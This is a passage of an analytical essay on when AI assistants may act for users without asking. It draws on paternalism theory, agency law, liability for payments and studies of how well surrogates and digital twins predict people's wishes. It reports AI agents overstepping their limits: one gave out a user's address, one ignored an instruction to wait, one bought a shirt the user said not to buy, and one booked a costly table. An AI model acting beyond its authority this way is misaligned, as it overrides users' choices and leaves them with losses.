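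This defense works best for people who can't be asked. The patient can't exercise sovereignty before she needs the blood, so acting in line with her commitments may be the most doctors can do for her autonomy. A user who can be reached by phone can still decide for themselves. An assistant that predicts their answer instead of asking takes that decision away from them and saves them only a few seconds. The user on the flight is more like the patient, although preventing a $40 loss is a much weaker reason to act than saving a life.

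### "The user will be glad"

Parents who make a child go to school are betting that the child will later see the point. Dworkin calls this *future-oriented consent* and thinks it places an important moral limit on parents' power. But parents may make this bet because children lack some of the abilities that rational decisions require, and an adult who has stopped using an app does not lack those abilities.

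Arneson, who defends hard paternalism himself, explains why, on Feinberg's view, a prediction that someone will be glad later cannot stand in for their consent. Young people may take up smoking knowing that older smokers tend to regret having started. If their choice is voluntary enough, stopping them for the sake of their older selves is still hard paternalism, because the decision belongs to their present selves. Similarly, an assistant that canceled the Portuguese course because it predicted the user would approve next year would be putting the user's predicted preference above their present choice.

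A deeper problem is that the action can create the approval. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) argues that people often go wrong when they conclude that they should do something because they will be glad they did it. Someone can reasonably come to prefer the life they have even if it wasn't the better option. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) considers whether this makes parents unreliable witnesses to the value of parenthood. They are glad that their particular children exist, and may not notice that this gladness would be reasonable whether or not becoming a parent was the better option.

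Suppose an assistant signs its user up for a choir without asking. A year later the user is delighted, and their closest friends are singers. If the assistant had picked a running club, the user might have been just as delighted, with different friends. The user's delight is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the choir was the better choice or that the assistant was entitled to make it.

A defender of later endorsement can reply that we should consider how the user would feel under every option, not only the one the assistant takes. If the user would be glad to have joined the choir, but equally glad of their free Tuesdays if they hadn't, their predicted gladness is no reason to choose either. If they would prefer the cancellation whether or not it happened, the prediction is some evidence of what is good for them. Many small errands would pass this test, since saving $40 doesn't change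 who a person's friends are or what they value. The objection is therefore most serious for unrequested actions that could change the course of someone's life.

A different problem with small errands is that the user may never learn what they lost. *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026), a paper on AI agents that take the initiative, argues that early action can change a situation so much that the evidence of a mistake disappears. If an assistant cancels a newspaper subscription, the user won't see the report on a school closure that would have reminded them why they paid for it. They don't complain, so the assistant's record shows a success. The paper adds that an agent's confidence reflects only the considerations it has taken into account. An assistant can be almost certain that nobody uses a storage plan without knowing about the photographs stored there.

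### "The user handed me this account"

Advance consent is something the user actually gave, unlike imagined agreement or predicted gladness. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who knew what the Sirens' song would do to him, so he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later commands. The crew may refuse to untie him because his change of mind is what he wanted to guard against. A user could similarly tell an assistant to block any purchase they attempt after midnight, and the assistant would then be following the user's own rule if it refused one at 1 a.m.

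Giving an assistant access to an account is a much less specific form of consent. Dworkin says that people who consent to a system of government, rather than to particular measures, are signing a more or less blank check, which needs carefully defined limits. The same is true of a user who connects a bank account so that an assistant can pay the bills, probably without any thought of the newspaper. The man whose Muse assistant gave his address to a buyer had chosen "always allow" and still did not think he had agreed to that. If people consent only to what they understand themselves to be accepting, access to an account is little evidence that the user consented to a particular use of it.

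On the other hand, nobody can list every future case, and an assistant with no discretion is of little use. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025), describe a user who asks for a better mobile phone contract. The assistant might compare offers, authorize the switch, cancel the old contract and arrange the transfer of the cancellation fees. If it seeks too little information before acting, it can make costly mistakes, and if it seeks too much, it loses the convenience users expect. Gabriel and colleagues recommend that assistants check in before high-stakes decisions. Unlike the user with the forgotten subscription, though, this user has asked for a result that requires a cancellation.

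Dworkin sets strict limits on the blank check. He thinks rational people would accept paternalistic laws as a kind of insurance against certain decisions, such as those that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, or made under extreme pressure. The authorities must carry a heavy burden of proof and choose the least restrictive way to achieve their aim, even if it is expensive or inconvenient. For an assistant, asking is less restrictive than acting and takes very little effort. So even under this defense of paternalism, an assistant would almost never be justified in canceling the subscription while it can reach the user. The defense better supports delaying something the user has ordered, such as transferring their savings to a stranger who is rushing them. Dworkin favors enforced waiting periods for some irreversible decisions.

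### Can a finished action be a nudge?

Economist Richard Thaler and legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a gentler kind of paternalism. They argue that people often choose badly by their own standards, and that any way of presenting options will influence what they choose. A cafeteria, for example, has to put some food at eye level, so it could put fruit there. Such a *nudge* steers people predictably without forbidding any option or making one much more costly, and it must be easy to avoid. Thaler and Sunstein call this approach libertarian paternalism because it aims to make people better off by their own judgment while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

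Philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected in 2010 that this leaves out part of what matters. Some nudges exploit flaws in people's thinking instead of giving them reasons, so a person may keep all their options but have less control over their own deliberation. Hausman and Welch did not accept that such influence is harmless merely because some influence is unavoidable, since deliberately shaping someone's choices differs from affecting them by chance. Disclosure may answer part of this worry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study of end-of-life care in which telling people that a default had been chosen for its effect did not weaken that effect. But a nudge that people know about can still work through inertia.

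Legal scholar Karen Yeung extended the criticism to what she called *hypernudges*, which use large amounts of data to tailor options to each person and adjust them continuously. A cafeteria shows everyone the same fruit, but an assistant can learn that its user agrees to nearly anything at 11 p.m. and responds better to "stop wasting $40" than to "cancel your newspaper". If it uses this knowledge to get a yes, the user has technically consented, but the assistant has done much of the choosing. An assistant can therefore steer users even when it asks, and better predictions of their reactions make this easier.

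An AI agent that cancels something for a user without being asked seems to go beyond nudging. A nudge influences a choice that the person then makes, while the cancellation takes effect before the user has chosen anything.

However, defaults can also take effect before people have thought about them. Thaler and Sunstein count automatic pension enrollment as a standard example of a nudge, though new employees may not have considered the plan before money leaves their pay. If an employer may do this because employees can easily opt out, it seems that an assistant may cancel a subscription that the user can easily restart.

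The comparison holds for a cancellation that the assistant reports promptly and the user can easily reverse, but not if the assistant hides it or it makes the user lose an old rate. Even when reversal is easy, the cases differ because an employer has to choose some default for employees who say nothing, whereas the subscription already has one, automatic renewal, which the user accepted when they signed up. The assistant doesn't have to replace that default and can point it out to the user instead. If the user never restarts a cancelled subscription, the assistant can't take that as approval, because people tend to stay with whatever default they find.

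### The kindly master and the bad chooser

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at will and the slave has to rely on his good nature. Pettit calls this *domination*, and regards it as an injury to freedom even if the master never interferes. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) list domination and unjustified paternalism as distinct ways an AI system can fail to give real assistance, which they understand as enabling people to advance the plans that matter to them.

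On this view, an assistant that forecasts welfare perfectly and always acts well would only be a kinder master. The master might instead be the developer. Gabriel and colleagues point out that a relationship between a person and an AI system always involves at least one third party, the developer, whose goals may differ from the user's. A company could update its assistant overnight to change what counts as a benefit, and millions of users would then depend on a judgment they had no part in. Gabriel and colleagues also treat benefiting users and respecting their autonomy as separate requirements, so meeting one would not make up for failing the other.

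For Pettit, interference is not domination when the person subject to it controls it. If someone gives a friend the key to their liquor cabinet, to be returned only at a day's notice, the friend who refuses to hand it over tonight interferes with the owner but does not dominate them, since the owner set the terms and can end the arrangement. Users are in a similar position if they can see what an assistant has done, narrow its authority and revoke it. A rule against unrequested actions is therefore not enough to prevent domination, because an assistant that asks every time but could ignore the answer still leaves the user dependent on its good behavior. Summer Yue had clearly told OpenClaw to wait, but she had no effective control over it.

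Arneson replies to critics of paternalism that leaving people alone also harms some people. Through no fault of their own, some are much worse than others at making decisions or carrying them out. They tend to end up worse off when nobody interferes, and would gain most from sensible interference. Because good choosers lose little without it, Arneson calls antipaternalism "an ideology of the good choosers". He was writing about laws, but the point also applies to AI assistants. An organized person cancels unused subscriptions without help, but someone who is depressed or overworked may leave an assistant's reminder unopened, as they did the renewal notice, and be charged another $40 next month.

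Standing permissions address part of this objection, because people who know they neglect tasks like canceling subscriptions can ask an assistant in advance to handle them. But people who put off these tasks may also put off adjusting their settings, so some of those who would gain most will never give permission. The same inattention makes them more vulnerable to the assistant's mistakes, since they are less likely than others to read its report, notice that it has canceled the wrong thing, and reverse it in time.

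## When may people act for others without being asked?

Employees, neighbors, doctors and investment managers sometimes act for people without being asked, and lawyers have argued for centuries about when they may. The rules vary by field and country, but under most of them a helper who could easily have asked has a weak case for acting unasked, however well they predicted what would help. Nobody wrote these rules for AI assistants, and courts have barely begun to apply them to AI.

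### What an agent may assume

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main American rules. It is not legislation, but courts often follow it. An agent has *actual authority* to do something if the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done.

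An agent's authority can be express or implied. OpenCasebook's *Agency* gives the example of an agent told to drive a package across the country. The agent has express authority to deliver the package and implied authority to buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, because the trip requires it, but no authority to buy a gaming system. When a user asks an AI agent to book a train, picking a seat is like buying the gasoline. Canceling a subscription while looking for a receipt is more like buying the gaming system, even though it saves the user money.

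When a principal sets a broad goal such as "help me spend less this year", the agent's authority depends on how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the principal's words and aims in context. That person would probably take the goal to cover the unused subscription. But the authority has to start from something the principal said or did, not just from the agent's belief that an action would benefit the principal.

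However, an agent's authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should predict the principal would no longer agree. Suppose an employer tells a secretary never to let anything lapse, and later sells a business. The secretary should stop renewing that business's license.

Agents have a duty to stay within their actual authority, so one who oversteps can owe the principal for the loss, even if the agent meant well. The principal can also approve the act afterward, which lawyers call *ratification*. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that this binds the principal as if the agent had held authority all along. A user who discovers the cancellation and says "good, leave it" has done something like this. The agent carries the risk until the principal actually approves, so predicting that the user will be glad is not enough. The approval generally has to be informed as well, so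 a user who thanked the assistant for dropping the storage plan could take that back on learning about the lost photographs, but doing so wouldn't recover them.

These rules don't apply neatly to software. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency law that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. So either the assistant is the user's tool or the company running it is the agent. This distinction could affect whether an act can be ratified. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a case about unwanted advertising texts in which a federal appeals court held that companies could not ratify the act of a sender that was not their agent.

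### The uninvited helper

A neighbor who repairs an absent owner's roof has no authority from anyone. Legal systems descended from Roman law, including those of France and Germany, cover such people under a doctrine called *negotiorum gestio*, or managing another's affairs without a mandate. *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)* (Jansen, 2012) traces the doctrine to social duties among Romans who were close to each other, such as looking after a friend's property or going to court for him.

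European scholars restated the doctrine in Book V of the Draft Common Frame of Reference, a model code that no country has enacted. Helpers must act mainly to benefit the other person and must have a reasonable ground for acting, unless the person promptly approves. They have no such ground if they could reasonably have found out what the person wanted but didn't, or if they knew or should have known that the person would object. While acting, they must take reasonable care, keep the person informed as far as possible, and seek consent before going further. Afterward they must report what they did and hand over anything they obtained. They can recover reasonable expenses, and sometimes a fee if they do such work for a living.

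Jansen reports an economic explanation for the doctrine, in which the law supplies the contract that the two people would have made if reaching an agreement had not been too difficult or expensive. This explanation again relies on hypothetical consent, but with a good reason for not getting actual consent. An assistant that canceled a subscription without asking a user it could reach would have no such reason, so it would have no reasonable ground under Book V. If it knew why the user paid for the newspaper, it would also be acting against the user's known wishes.

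The case for canceling is stronger when the user is on a long flight, but it still has problems. Jansen notes that writers who treat the doctrine as an imaginary contract have limited it to preventing harm, since nobody has to tolerate interference that is merely useful. A $40 renewal is a very small harm. The provider could also defeat the cancellation by promptly rejecting it, as Book V of the model code allows for one-sided legal acts by uninvited helpers.

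Jansen also explains that courts have traditionally used objective criteria to judge whether the help was useful or fitted the person's interests and wishes. A helper who wrongly concluded that it did could not claim reimbursement, even if they had been careful. An assistant that acts on predicted welfare would face the same problem whenever its prediction was wrong, even if no better prediction was available.

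Jansen thinks the European scholars modeled their rules too closely on rescues. The older doctrine also gave people claims against those who interfered in their affairs without the right to, including those who did so for selfish reasons. These claims may be the more valuable part of the doctrine for users of AI assistants. Anyone who takes over your affairs owes you care and an account of what they did, whether or not they should have stepped in.

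English and American judges have been much less welcoming to uninvited helpers. In the 1886 English case *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance Co*, a man had paid the premiums on a mortgaged insurance policy, and the court refused to give him priority over the lender. Lord Justice Bowen said that liabilities "are not to be forced upon people behind their backs". In 1928, Lorenzen wrote in *The Negotiorum Gestio in Roman and Modern Civil Law* that under Anglo-American law, people who intervene have to pay for any damage they do and gain no rights, unless a sense of duty required them to help.

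Woodward, in *The Law Of Quasi Contracts*, listed the situations in which a helper might be paid, including saving a life, burying the dead and preserving property. Saving a life always counts as dutiful, according to *The Plaintiff An Appropriate Intervenor*, a section of the same work. Saving property counts if the danger is so close that a warning probably couldn't reach the owner in time. Courts are more generous to people who already have someone's goods in their care. These people can often recover the cost of preserving the goods without instructions, according to LegalGuide.ie's *Necessary Assistance*. In an English case of 1874, a railway put an uncollected horse in a livery stable, and the owner had to pay the bill.

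Sheehan (2006), in *Negotiorum Gestio*, argues that English law has its own version of the doctrine and that its reputation for coldness toward uninvited helpers is misleading. The two traditions disagree mainly about whether the helper gets paid. Neither gives much support to someone who cancels a subscription when they could have messaged the owner first, because the cancellation is less urgent than feeding the horse was that night.

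### The unconscious patient

Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent if waiting would risk death or serious harm, nobody with authority to decide for the patient is available, and the doctors know of no refusal. Lawyers often call this implied consent, even though the patient has done nothing to indicate agreement.

The permission covers only actions that can't wait. In *Murray v. McMurchy*, a 1949 Canadian case, a surgeon performing a Caesarean section found tumors in the wall of the patient's womb. He tied her fallopian tubes to spare her the dangers of another pregnancy. The court held him liable because the procedure was convenient to do then but not urgent. He may well have been right about the danger, but she could have decided for herself once she woke. An assistant that cancels a subscription because it is already searching the user's mailbox for a receipt has much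 the same justification, that acting now is convenient.

The emergency rule does not permit treatment that a patient is known to have refused, even if it would save the patient's life. In *Malette v. Shulman*, an Ontario doctor gave blood to a woman left unconscious by a car crash. She carried a signed card saying she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused transfusions. The doctor believed she needed the blood to survive, but in 1990 the province's Court of Appeal upheld a $20,000 award against him.

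If a patient remains unable to decide, someone else, usually a relative, must decide for them. Under *substituted judgment*, the relative asks what this patient would choose, given their values, beliefs and past remarks. Under the *best interests* standard, the relative or doctor asks what would be best for the patient, weighing factors such as pain and the chance of recovery. Many American states use substituted judgment when there is enough evidence of the patient's values, and otherwise use best interests. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 uses best interests but requires the decision-maker to consider the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, so its standard overlaps with substituted judgment.

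Predicting that the user would say yes resembles the medical standard of substituted judgment, while predicting that the user would be better off resembles the best-interests standard. If welfare is defined narrowly, the two predictions lead to opposite conclusions about the newspaper. But doctors use these standards only for patients who can't decide for themselves, and most users can. Even relatives are often wrong about what a patient would want.

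### The manager who need not ask

Investors often give a manager a *discretionary mandate*, an agreement that lets the manager buy and sell within stated aims and limits without asking about each trade. In the United States, a broker needs the customer's written authorization before trading on the broker's own judgment, and the firm has to accept the arrangement. A customer who orders 100 shares of a named company can leave the price and timing to the broker for the rest of that day without written authorization, but the broker needs it to choose which company to buy.

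The client gives up a say over each trade and gets other protections in exchange. Under suitability rules, the firm must learn about the client's finances, aims and tolerance for losses, and choose investments that fit them. Under the duty of loyalty, an investment adviser must serve the client's interests and disclose conflicts. A manager who trades constantly to earn commissions breaks the rules even if the mandate allowed every trade.

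A mandate is the clearest case in which someone may act on a forecast of another person's welfare without asking each time, but it depends on a good deal of asking beforehand. An "always allow" setting may lack most of what makes a mandate acceptable. The man whose assistant gave out his address had granted a permission, but no one had found out what he was trying to achieve or what he would mind. A proper mandate for subscriptions might let an assistant cancel streaming services under $50 a month without asking, exclude the newspaper, and require a monthly report. The assistant should be able to explain why each cancellation fell within the mandate.

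### Who pays for an unapproved purchase?

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an assistant to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the assistant buys it anyway. Vogel's *EqualAI CEO* (2026) recounts a similar case. The investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table, and he was left with a $200 cancellation fee.

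Under agency law, neither purchase was made with actual authority. The seller may still have a claim against the user through *apparent authority*, which exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that someone may act for the principal. A retailer that receives an order from a customer's own account, with the customer's saved card, has a fair argument for apparent authority. If the claim succeeds, the user would have to recover the money from the bank or the assistant's maker.

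A user's right to a refund from the bank depends on whether the payment counts as unauthorized. *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which handles payment disputes for merchants, sets out the tests.

| Payment | It is unauthorized if | What the user can then lose |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card or bank transfer | Someone else started it without actual authority, and the user got no benefit | $50 if reported within two business days, up to $500 after that, and more if the user misses a 60-day deadline |
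| US credit card | Someone without actual, implied or apparent authority used the card, and the user got no benefit | $50 at most |
| UK payment | The payer did not consent in the way agreed with the provider | Usually little or nothing, unless the payer acted with fraud or gross negligence |

The debit card test seems to favor the shirt buyer, who expressly said not to buy. But the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the rule, has officially interpreted it differently for people who give their card to a relative or coworker. If that person spends more than they were supposed to, the cardholder bears the loss until they tell the bank to stop accepting the person's payments. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin, applies the same reasoning to AI. Once the user has supplied the credentials, a payment is presumed to be authorized,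 even if the assistant went beyond what the user intended. The rationale is that the user chose whom to trust and the bank couldn't know about the user's private limits.

Other readers of the rule are less sure. Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) finds that the rule offers no clear framework for an assistant that violates instructions. Chargeflow notes that regulators haven't said whether an AI system counts as a person to whom someone can hand a card. Even if it doesn't count, that might not help the user, because the bank could then argue that the user made the payment with a faulty tool. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), however, warns that banks may have to pay for assistants' mistakes, because they must correct certain payment errors.

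Credit cards have a lower cap, but Goodwin thinks apparent authority is broad enough that it arguably covers an assistant exceeding its instructions. According to Chargeflow, the October 24, 2026 edition of Visa's rules requires an assistant's payment provider to use only criteria the cardholder has set, yet makes the cardholder responsible for whatever the provider does. Buying the shirt would therefore break Visa's rules, but the user would still be responsible for the purchase, at least until they invoked a right under ordinary dispute rules or federal law. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November that American Express was the only card company offering protection against incorrect AI purchases.

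None of this helps the user whose subscription the assistant cancels, because a cancellation isn't a payment. If the user loses an old rate, they have no charge to dispute and would have to make a claim against the assistant's maker under general contract or negligence law.

### What the payment records prove

In the shirt example, the retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the assistant's maker can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. These records may all be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The user may have approved the assistant's access to the store weeks earlier, and the digital token from that approval still works at checkout because the retailer doesn't see the instruction not to buy.

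Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol partly to close this gap, and in April 2026 donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes the protocol's two main records, an Intent Mandate and a Cart Mandate, as cryptographic signatures that tie a transaction to the limits the consumer stated. If a user signs a mandate for a shirt under $30 and the assistant buys one for $80, the mismatch should be visible in the records. A retailer that required a mandate would also have had a reason to refuse to sell the unapproved shirt.

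A valid signature proves less when the instruction is vague. If a user signs a mandate to "buy what I need for the trip", the signature shows that they approved some purchases, but not whether a $300 suitcase was one of them. The records also don't determine who pays. FBT Gibbons stresses that they are private technical arrangements rather than consumer protection law, so a user might be able to prove that the assistant disobeyed and still not get a refund.

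In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require assistants with delegated authority to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct a federal standards agency to identify or develop ways to verify that authority. Fortune notes that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence linking the user's instruction to the retailer's and payment service's records.

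### What courts and regulators have decided

Courts have so far ruled mostly on related questions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same year, a federal court in California let a job applicant's discrimination claim proceed on the theory that Workday, whose software screens applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. That theory fits the idea that the company, not the program, is the agent. Neither case involved an assistant acting for a consumer. Amazon's 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity involved one, but it concerned whether an assistant that had customers' permission to shop in their accounts also needed the store's permission.

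Vogel reports that California law now stops companies from escaping civil liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously. A user still has to show that the company did something wrong. Chargeflow found no guidance on AI assistants from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as of November 2026. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, and warned companies against using agents to avoid blame. In Britain, the Treasury asked whether payment rules on consent and liability need to change, and had not published its response by mid-November.

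### When the assistant's maker profits

Suppose the assistant cancels the newspaper and signs the user up for a cheaper news bundle, whose publisher pays the assistant's maker a commission. A human agent who did this secretly would breach the duty of loyalty, even if the user ended up better off. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit and may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business. The rule applies even without proof that the principal lost money, because an agent who is paid to favor a deal is a poor judge of it.

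The principal can consent to the commission, but only after the agent discloses the facts that would affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also cover a particular transaction, or a specified type of transaction that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the work. A line in an assistant's terms of service saying that "partners may compensate us" probably wouldn't be enough. Users would also have to establish that the assistant's maker is their agent, which is difficult. OpenAI has committed to optimizing for the user's benefit and not for revenue, but a published commitment is not necessarily a legal duty that a user can enforce.

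The European Union may create such a duty directly. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, 2026, would set new consumer protection rules, and Chargeflow describes Article 26 as covering AI agents that make contracts for consumers. At first use, the consumer would choose whether the assistant must confirm every contract, only some, or none. Even a consumer who chose "none" would have to confirm a contract if the provider was paid for proposing it or had a conflict of interest with the merchant. The proposal therefore accepts advance authorization except where the provider's own interests make its judgment suspect. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, but that the European Parliament and Council have yet to take positions.

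A rule about confirming contracts doesn't cover an assistant's silence. If a user hasn't opened a paid subscription from the assistant's maker in eight months, the company profits when the assistant doesn't mention it. A human agent's duty of loyalty applies to all matters connected with the agency, so it could cover that silence, but the user would have to notice the silence before they could enforce the duty.

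## How well can an assistant predict what is good for someone?

Relatives who predict a patient's treatment choices get about a third of them wrong. Language models that have read hundreds of a person's answers can miss much of how that person differs from others. Both relatives and models are better at predicting what most people would choose. Even a correct prediction of someone's choice doesn't show that the choice is good for them, which an assistant would need to know to act for their good.

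### Relatives and partners

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies of how well relatives and other surrogates predict which treatments a patient would choose. In each study, researchers described a medical situation, such as a coma after a major stroke, and asked patients whether they would want a particular treatment. They separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the patient's answer. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and more than 19,000 answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had picked were no more accurate than next of kin.

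Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't make surrogates more accurate overall either, although results vary between studies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review that puts the median agreement at 71%, includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which such conversations made surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know" but no more accurate.

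These percentages can also make surrogates look more knowledgeable than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether a patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of the patients said yes, so a stranger who guessed yes for every patient would have been right more often than the surrogates. The study also reported kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.18 for this question and close to zero for another.

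Shalowitz and colleagues tried something similar on harder questions in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). Their rule ignored the individual and predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. These cases were easier than those in the full review.

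All these studies measure whether one person can predict another's answer to a hypothetical question. The surrogates weren't making real decisions under stress, so their true accuracy may be lower, and nobody can check it against what an unconscious patient would have said at the time. The studies also don't measure welfare, since the treatment a patient would choose may not be the best one for them.

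### What a gift is worth to its recipient

Buying a gift is closer to what an assistant might do with a user's card, because the giver spends money on a guess about what someone else will value. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, asked 86 economics students at Yale about their holiday presents. They estimated that the givers had spent $438 on average, but said they would have paid only $313 for the same gifts. In a follow-up survey, he asked 58 students how much cash they would accept in place of each gift. By this measure, gifts other than cash were worth about 84% of their price. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so Waldfogel concluded that the true loss was between a tenth and a third of what the givers spent.

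The loss depended on who gave the gift:

| Giver | Value of noncash gifts, as a share of price | Share of gifts that were cash or gift certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 98.8% | 6.1% |
| Parent | 86.5% | 9.6% |
| Sibling | 86.2% | 5.8% |
| Aunt or uncle | 64.4% | 14.3% |
| Grandparent | 62.9% | 42.3% |

Some of these groups are small, and the figure for friends is especially uncertain. Still, grandparents were the worst at picking presents and by far the most likely to give money, which lets the recipient choose. Many of them apparently knew that they had little idea what the recipient wanted.

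Other economists have found that people value gifts at more than their price. The American Economic Association's *Did holiday gift giving just create a multi-billion-dollar loss for the economy?* (2015) describes a survey of travelers in train stations and airports, who valued the typical gift at 111% of its price. In another study, researchers offered people real money for presents they brought to a laboratory. The average value was 135% of the price, perhaps partly because people grow attached to what they own. Waldfogel's later work partly avoids this problem by comparing gifts with things people bought for themselves, which they also own. According to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, he found that people's own purchases gave them 10 to 18% more value per dollar than gifts did.

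Gift valuations are better evidence about welfare than surrogate studies, because they measure what something was worth to a person who has received it. But they leave out much of what a gift can be worth. Waldfogel told his students to ignore sentimental value, and someone might put a low price on a dictionary that later helps them finish a degree. He also points out that a giver can choose better than the recipient would by finding something the recipient didn't know about. An assistant can do the same when it notices a refund or a cheaper tariff. It is then relying on a fact the user lacks, and needs much less insight into the user's tastes than it would to choose a sweater.

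### Machines that predict a patient's wishes

If a crude rule can predict a patient's wishes as well as the family can, a better rule might predict them more accurately. Bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler have proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model that would learn from a large survey how people with different characteristics want doctors to treat them. Shalowitz and colleagues had already sketched how this could work. In their example, a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia, and nobody knows whether he would want antibiotics. A doctor would enter his characteristics and condition into a computer and might learn that 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics.

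Critics object that this treats the man as a sample of his group. He may have had his own reasons for wanting antibiotics, and respecting his autonomy seems to mean acting on those reasons, not on what other men with doctorates think. Defenders can reply that the predictor is for cases in which doctors have no evidence of the patient's own wishes, and that relatives use generalizations too. Another worry is that the predictor would push families aside. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that the prediction could only inform the family's decision, or that people could say in advance whether they would rather trust a relative or the computer. They leave open whether patients care more about which decision gets made or who makes it.

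In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues responded to the complaint about group statistics by proposing a *personalized* patient preference predictor, a language model trained on material from the patient's own life, such as emails, social media posts, medical records and past treatment decisions. Its predictions could then draw on what the patient had valued and why. A consumer assistant with access to someone's mailbox could do something similar. But people usually write emails for everyday purposes, not to record their views on ventilators, and they may have changed their minds since. A language model can also write a moving explanation that the patient would never have given. Letting people inspect and correct their model while they are well would help with some of these problems, though few could foresee every question it might be used to answer.

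A person's writing may also reveal less about them than it seems to. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could use people's texts to predict their scores on personality questionnaires. Many predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's default prediction. The average error could still be low, because most people score near the average. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. The study tested personality scores rather than treatment choices, and GPT-4 is an old model, so these findings are only a reason to read similar results with caution.

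### Digital twins

Researchers have tested predictions about individuals most thoroughly with *digital twins*, which are models that use detailed information about a real person to predict how that person would answer new questions. The best of these tests also ask people the same questions twice, two weeks apart, because inconsistency in people's own answers limits how accurately anyone could predict them.

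For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their life and views, and they also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers have since rerun the predictions with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected answers to about 500 questions from 2,058 Americans, covering personality, reasoning, economic preferences and much else. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited those participants back for 19 new studies and compared 1,784 of them with their AI twins on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article.

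| Test | Digital twin | Prediction without personal information | Same person, asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues: social survey, share of answers matched | 72.8% | 59.3% (the most common answer) | 79.5% |
| Park and colleagues: money games, average error (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.28 (the group's average choice) | 0.21 |
| Toubia and colleagues: 17 tasks, average closeness to the person's answers | 71.7% | 59.2% (random answers) | 81.7% |
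| Peng and colleagues: 19 new studies, average closeness | 74.8% | 73.4% (a model told nothing about the person) | Not measured |

Toubia and colleagues report that their twins matched people's answers 88% as well as those people matched their own answers when asked again. Random answers would have scored 72% on the same measure, so the twins covered a little over half the distance between random guessing and people's own consistency. In Peng and colleagues' new studies, giving the model hundreds of a person's answers improved accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points over giving it none. Giving it just 14 demographic facts worked almost as well as giving it the hundreds of answers.

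Average closeness doesn't measure how well the twins rank people by how keen they are on an idea. The ranking can be correct even if every twin is one point off in the same direction. Peng and colleagues therefore also calculated, for each question, the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. It averaged 0.20, where 1 would mean a perfect match in ranking and 0 none. A model given only demographics scored 0.15, so the extra information helped here, but not by much.

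Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why twins can look accurate while knowing little about anyone. They split each person's answer into four parts:

*answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular view on this question + noise*

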